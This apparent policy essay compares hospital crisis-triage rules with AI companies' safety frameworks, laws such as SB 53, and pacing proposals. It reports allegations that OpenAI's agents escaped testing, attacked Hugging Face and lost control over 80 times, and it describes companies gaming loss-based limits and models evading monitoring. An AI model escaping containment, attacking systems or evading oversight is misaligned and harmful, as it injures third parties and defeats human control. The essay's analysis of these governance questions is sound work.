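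Suppose a hospital's last ventilator is supporting a man who is deteriorating, and its protocol would give it to a woman with a better chance of survival. If the doctor withdraws the ventilator, the man's family can point to a specific act that led to his death. If the doctor leaves him on it, the woman dies without a ventilator, and her family may never learn that the protocol favored her. Without special protection, the doctor is legally safer ignoring the protocol. Immunity for following it removes most of that difference in risk. A penalty for ignoring it would make withdrawal the safer choice, but states generally did not impose one.

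An AI company is much less likely to be sued for holding back a dangerous model, so immunity would add little. A possible exception is an agreement among rivals to pause together, which competition authorities might treat as collusion. Otherwise, the law can strengthen a company's promise mainly by penalizing a breach.

### Too little protection for doctors, and too much

Twelve states gave healthcare providers specific legal relief during the pandemic. Many of the nine state declarations also included broad legal protections. Even if the two groups did not overlap, at least 30 of the 51 jurisdictions provided neither. The federal PREP Act gave some immunity for using ventilators and other COVID-19 countermeasures, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered decisions to withhold them.

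ASPR TRACIE concluded that the lack of state protection "essentially precludes any structured triage", because a court could intervene in a triage decision or hold staff liable for it. For example, a family might ask a judge to order the hospital to keep a patient on a ventilator. Structured triage is also more exposed to lawsuits than bedside rationing, because the triage team leaves a written record.

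This account persuasively explains why hospital lawyers would advise against triage, but "precludes" is probably too strong. In a malpractice case, a court normally considers what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same circumstances, including a severe shortage. Providence in Anchorage also used its triage team three weeks before Alaska activated its protocols for hospitals. Immunity alone was not enough to bring about triage either, since Arizona granted it in April 2020 and its hospitals apparently never triaged formally. Legal protection may remove one obstacle, but hospitals still need a recognizable trigger and a protocol that fits the shortage.

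The broad immunity that some states granted at the start of the pandemic had the opposite fault. A hospital with empty beds had less legal reason to maintain its usual standards, and one that was filling up had less reason to try a difficult transfer before lowering them. Arizona at least tied its immunity for triage decisions to a state-approved protocol. A state could also require evidence of a real shortage and of an attempt to transfer the patient.

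Other states protected only decisions about treating COVID-19 patients, and ASPR TRACIE warned that this could make fair allocation harder. For example, if a COVID-19 patient and a car crash victim both need the last ventilator, a law that protects staff only when they refuse the COVID-19 patient gives them a legal reason to choose the crash victim, even if the COVID-19 patient is more likely to survive. Immunity would then become a criterion for allocating ventilators, though no ethics committee had chosen it.

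Legal gaps also affected load-balancing. ASPR TRACIE thought moving patients and supplies between states could play a substantial role, but found no authorities, resources or protections to support it. A hospital near a state border could therefore face legal uncertainty over an interstate transfer that would have spared it from triage.

### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow that framework, as Fortune (2026) noted when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex.

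A company covered by SB 53 must also publish a safety report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If it changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature later amended it, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

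The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice works differently because companies choose whether to sign it. Signing gives them a recognized way to show that they are meeting their duties under the binding EU AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety and security framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and implement it. They may have to publish only a summary. A company that does not sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

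| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | California attorney general | New York attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
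| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to determine whether such a company releases a model. A finding that the company broke its own safety rules could do more damage, because customers and investors would no longer have to rely on a watchdog's reading of the text.

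OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued the following August that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the proposed change might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### Whether the duty leads to vaguer promises

Requiring a company to follow its own framework makes precise promises riskier to publish. If a company promises to stop training within 24 hours of a certain test result, a prosecutor can check whether it did, whereas if it promises "appropriate" measures, the prosecutor first has to prove what was appropriate. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but largely lets the company decide how strict to be about each.

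OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the best test of this so far because it can be compared with the company's voluntary 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI designated the newer document as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its EU framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
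| Highest cybersecurity level | Attacks on many well-defended systems without human help | Nearly the same definition |
| Response at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable, with no separate promise to halt |
| Models still in development | Safeguards required at Critical, whatever the release plans | Mainly covers models released externally, and some internal use |
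| Harm covered | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |

The triggers are about as specific as before, and the 2026 document covers much smaller disasters, but the promised responses are vaguer. OpenAI does not list the safeguards that each level requires, so the requirement at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute has no clear counterpart. It describes most of its levels for loss of control as "exploratory". It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again. OpenAI could hardly violate a statement such as "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

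OpenAI was more exact about procedure. It will publish material changes within 30 days, assess the framework at least every 12 months, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The law or the EU code sets a standard for most of these matters, and the document tends to be looser where regulators left the choice to OpenAI.

This is consistent with the worry that legal force makes texts vaguer, but it does not prove that the law caused the vagueness. Months before SB 53 became law, critics had complained that the 2025 framework did not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide. The full framework that OpenAI gives EU regulators may also be more detailed than its public summary.

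It is clearer that OpenAI separated the text it must follow from the text containing its more demanding promises. Anthropic had done something similar in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation lets a company experiment with an ambitious policy without making every sentence a legal risk, but the public may assume that the ambitious document is the enforceable one.

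Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying minimum responses or by having a regulator approve each framework. Arizona did roughly this for hospitals when it tied immunity to a state-approved protocol, so a hospital could not gain immunity by writing a vague protocol of its own.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California also used OpenAI's voluntary promises in a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against the company in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law instead of SB 53.

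SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. Most of the incidents that companies must report under it involve death or injury, and the attack apparently hurt nobody. The models were also experimental, while OpenAI's compliance document mainly covers released ones. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, whichever document described them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI failed to implement continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. If the state succeeds in arguing that OpenAI misled the public, a company could be penalised over a safety promise even if it left that promise out of its compliance document.

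The complaint is one side's account, and California makes its allegations "based on information and belief". The parties agree on some of the facts, but not on the claims that liability depends on.

| What California says | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI has acknowledged this |
| OpenAI did not notice until days later | Consistent with OpenAI's own account, and KQED reports that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by itself |
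| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI told it so, and OpenAI's public reply did not dispute the number |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped | Alleged |
| OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public | Alleged, and central to the case |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged, while OpenAI says it engaged constructively |

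The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because a loss of control could be anything from a minor breach of a test environment to an attack on another company. California alleges obstruction partly because OpenAI would not provide enough detail to tell which. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

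OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. This has some support, because four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law that month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several companies were investigating attacks by their models. But a widespread failure can still be unlawful, and OpenAI's reply does not address the claim that the company misdescribed its own safeguards.

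Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the nonprofits' case shows that private groups can at least try to enforce safety promises. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, although the state could argue for a much higher count based on the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up gains from the alleged violations. A court order to stop risky testing would probably matter more than the penalties. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. OpenAI could end that pause on its own, which it could not do with a court-ordered halt.

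### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (called SpaceX in later accounts). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

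The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The administration and the companies agreed on dates in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
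| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders should be able to tell fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor or published a roadmap. They will find it harder to judge whether the minimum standards are any good, since those are internal. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an audit that takes years.

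These promises have deadlines and, apart from the auditors' findings, do not depend on what a model can do. They do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model, and the accord itself carries no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that falsely claimed to have met a deadline could still face a suit like California's, but a company that openly missed one would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

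## How far the hospital record applies to AI companies

Nearly every US state had crisis conditions in its hospitals at some point during the pandemic, while AI companies have had only a few occasions to keep or break a promise about a dangerous model. It is therefore tempting to use the hospital record to predict what the companies will do. Anyone who does so relies on an argument from analogy, which runs roughly as follows:

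1. Crisis standards of care and frontier safety frameworks are both conditional rules that people wrote before they needed them.
2. In hospitals, officials often failed to declare that the condition had been met, and the criteria for allocating care had faults that nobody had tested for.
3. This happened because the trigger was hard to recognize, because whoever declared it would take the blame, and because few outsiders examined the criteria in advance.
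4. AI commitments share these features.
5. AI commitments will therefore tend to fail in the same ways.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is true but adds little support to the argument. A fire insurance policy is also a promise to act if a stated condition is met, and insurers usually pay because customers know when their house has burned down and can sue. Conditional promises can therefore work well, so the argument depends on what went wrong in hospitals and why.

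ASPR TRACIE found that nearly all the states that never declared crisis standards had crisis conditions at times, which is good evidence that declarations failed. Alabama's exclusions and the errors in SOFA were real faults in the criteria, but almost no hospital ranked patients by a protocol, so researchers have had to estimate the harm with simulations. A serious fault can clearly remain in a rule for ten years, but nobody knows how many patients such faults harmed.

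The claim about causes is the weakest part. The evidence that governors feared blame is mostly one expert's testimony, Wynia's. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* also points to ignorance as a cause. Health workers had almost no training in how to work under disaster conditions, senior leaders did not always know what decisions their staff were making at the bedside, and clinicians often lacked information about their own hospital's supplies. Cost also mattered, because many remedies for shortages of protective equipment seemed too expensive or too much trouble, even though the 2009 influenza pandemic had already exposed the risk.

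If ignorance was the main cause, AI companies should do better, because they are smaller and can keep their staff informed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a named officer in charge of carrying it out and commits the company to showing complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. These arrangements are sensible, and most hospitals lacked them, but they do little about cost or blame.

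Some of the suspected causes apply to AI commitments more clearly than others do. The triggers are hard to recognize, and Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The executives who declare that a threshold has been reached also have to answer for the cost. Untested criteria are less of a problem, because a company can attack its own safeguards before release and count how often they fail. Hospitals had no such routine for testing their protocols.

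The conclusion only partly fits the AI record. Governors mostly stayed silent, but Anthropic and OpenAI have declared several thresholds met or possibly met since May 2025. Most of those declarations led to safeguards that the companies could manage. But Anthropic removed its promise to halt, and OpenAI could read its own narrowly when Astra approached the company's highest threshold. Some governors similarly helped hospitals cope but avoided declaring crisis standards of care. The analogy therefore gives more reason to expect companies to avoid the most demanding response than to expect them to say nothing.

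### Where hospitals and companies differ

A doctor who ignores a triage protocol usually wants to avoid denying someone care, while a company that ignores a safety threshold wants to avoid falling behind its rivals. The company's decision is harder to justify, because the doctor's at least protects some patients and the company's does little for the people its safeguards are meant to protect.

But restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract good staff and rivals then copy those practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Governors had no comparable reward for being the first to declare a crisis.

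This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, and he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei's mechanism probably works best for practices that rivals can copy easily. A company is less likely to copy a rival's long pause just to please a job candidate.

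Triage and a pause in AI development also harm different people. Triage can kill a particular patient whose family is in the hospital, and nobody can reverse the decision. A pause costs the company money and delays benefits such as new medicines for people nobody can name, but the company can end it if the fear proves unfounded. This should make AI promises easier to keep, though by less than it seems. The company can calculate the sales it lost to a pause, but the people the pause saved from an attack are also unknown.

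A model's dangerous abilities are harder to see than a hospital shortage because a poor test may miss them entirely, which puts AI companies at a disadvantage. But visible shortages were not enough to make the hospital rules work, since many states made no crisis declaration while their doctors were openly describing the strain. Companies also have an advantage, since they can test a model repeatedly before releasing it, whereas a hospital cannot choose when patients arrive.

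Hospital crises pass, so an official who delayed a decision could hope the surge would end before anyone had to make it. An AI company that avoids the decision will face it again with its next, more capable model. This makes it harder for the company to stay silent indefinitely and gives outsiders repeated chances to check whether it keeps its promises. But the danger that prompts an AI pause doesn't subside by itself, so the pause has to last until safeguards are adequate or the company gives up waiting. A promise with no time limit could therefore become very expensive. On balance, this difference probably makes AI promises harder to keep.

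### When rivals have to wait together

Competition is the most important difference. Hospitals also compete, but a hospital with free beds can take patients from a full one, and such transfers were often enough to avoid triage. If Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI cannot reduce the danger Anthropic is dealing with and may take its customers.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. The table gives invented payoffs for one company.

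| | Rival waits | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company carries on | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one point more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get if both stopped.

Now suppose each company promises to wait as long as the other does, and loses 2 points if it is caught carrying on while its rival waits. If q is the chance of being caught, carrying on while the rival waits is worth 4 − 2q points on average. Waiting is worth 3 points, so it is at least as good when q is one half or more. As in the earlier model of when promises hold, the result depends heavily on whether others would notice a breach.

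A company's conditional promise to wait lapses if its rival carries on, and carrying on is then the better choice again. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both companies wait or that neither does. The promise can keep companies waiting, but it doesn't get them to start waiting.

There are some signs that they want to. In July 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior figures from Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. By mid-September OpenAI had been talking with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

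The signers agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

The agreement among Arizona's competing hospitals is the best hospital precedent for a shared trigger, but it depended partly on the governor's order that they join the transfer line. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* recommends requiring every hospital to join such a system and deciding before a disaster how many patients each will accept. No authority plays the governor's role for AI companies.

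### Anthropic's provisions about its rivals

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safety measures. It also makes a weaker commitment. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

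These conditions address the same collective action problem that led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The provisions are still a weak form of shared trigger, because only Anthropic has adopted them. The provision about matching competitors requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive company could keep it from taking effect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a provision applies. It thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which companies must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

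### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI proposed a trigger that several companies could adopt. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which is about 0.69 in this example. Lower values of either measure mean better prediction.

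*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Companies would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply, but he published OpenAI's scores, which competitors could use to gauge the company's progress.

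OpenAI went further on November 30, when *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each successive threshold, developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before going on, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

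Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's essay within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

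Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. He warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

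Like SOFA, pretraining loss is a convenient number that captures only part of what matters. But Kaplan found the misranking before any company had adopted the proposed rule, by applying it to past models. Most states had not checked their protocols against old patient records before COVID-19.

Other critics agreed that loss cannot be the only measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might have stopped GPT-4.5 but almost no other model in that period, although the models improved greatly. Scores also depend on the training data and on how a company splits text into pieces, so different companies' scores may not be comparable. Hospitals had the same problem when some counted only staffed beds and others counted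 all beds.

Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, mainly for following one company's models over time. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom he quotes, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A trigger combining these measures would be harder to game but would give companies more to argue about.

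In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already suggested a different approach, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement needs no capability threshold, so nobody has to prove first that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

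### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Both would limit how quickly one model can help build the next. The aim is to prevent runaway self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on a better one until people can no longer keep up.

If each model has to help build the next, a wait of W days allows at most 365/W new generations a year, however fast the models work. The last two columns of the table assume that work on the next model stops during the wait.

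| Wait | Maximum generations a year | Added to a 180-day development cycle | Added to a 20-day development cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 8% | 70% |
| 60 days | 6 | 33% | 300% |
| 90 days | 4 | 50% | 450% |

The wait therefore adds proportionally little time while development takes months, but a great deal if AI shortens it to weeks. This is useful because the rule would slow development most in the situation Amodei fears. The 14-day version would still allow up to 26 generations a year, so on its own it would do little to prevent a runaway process.

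Work would not stop during a waiting period, because staff could continue with older models and only the newest one would be restricted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's warning that, under a limit on pretraining, companies could use the time to find better training methods. They could do the same during a waiting period.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would end on a fixed date, even if nobody had established that the model was safe. OpenAI's limit would hold until companies could monitor their models well enough. That offers more protection, but it could last for years, and Anthropic dropped its own promise partly because it feared a pause that long. The waiting period is easier to keep and to check. Kaplan thinks his measures could be combined with Amodei's proposal.

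Some of Anthropic's critics want much more than a delay. Nolan reports that on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A former employee who had resigned over safety concerns spoke at the protest. The protest took place 11 days before Amodei proposed the waiting period, but a two-week trial is unlikely to satisfy the protesters.

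A US law would also leave companies elsewhere free to carry on. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to combine international coordination on safety with continued export controls. He and Mowshowitz both think US companies have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That lead is a good answer to concerns about foreign competition during a wait of a few months, but a weaker one for a limit with no end date.

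### The limits of the evidence

Nearly all the hospital evidence comes from one pandemic. The US states are not independent tests, because they faced the same virus at about the same time and many had planned from the same national guidance. Most of the evidence about how hospitals behaved comes from the US. The Canadian, British and German examples concern how people wrote and changed rules, but show little about what doctors did when beds ran out.

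COVID-19 was also an unusual disaster because it caused slow, uneven shortages. Hospitals adopted crisis measures immediately after the Joplin tornado, and a record based on sudden disasters might make declaring a crisis look much easier. The pandemic record's bias toward slow shortages may be helpful for AI, since models also tend to approach thresholds in small steps.

Hanfling and Wynia, two of the main reviewers of the hospital response, had helped write crisis guidance. They therefore had more reason to blame officials for not following the guidance than to blame its design, although they criticized both.

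There is less evidence about AI companies than about hospitals. Two companies account for nearly all the declared thresholds, and in the one case that came close to requiring a halt, OpenAI had just had a serious security incident. Thirty-nine states are known to have had crisis conditions without declaring them, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many models reached a threshold without a declaration, so it is impossible to say whether companies declare more reliably than governors did.

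Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own documents, which can be accurate and still omit decisions that went badly. Researchers learned about bedside rationing largely by interviewing clinicians, some of whom contradicted their hospitals' accounts. Nobody seems to have published comparable interviews with AI company staff about thresholds. However, the rules for OpenAI's embedded assessors provide for discussions with employees, so the assessors may be able to gather some of this evidence.
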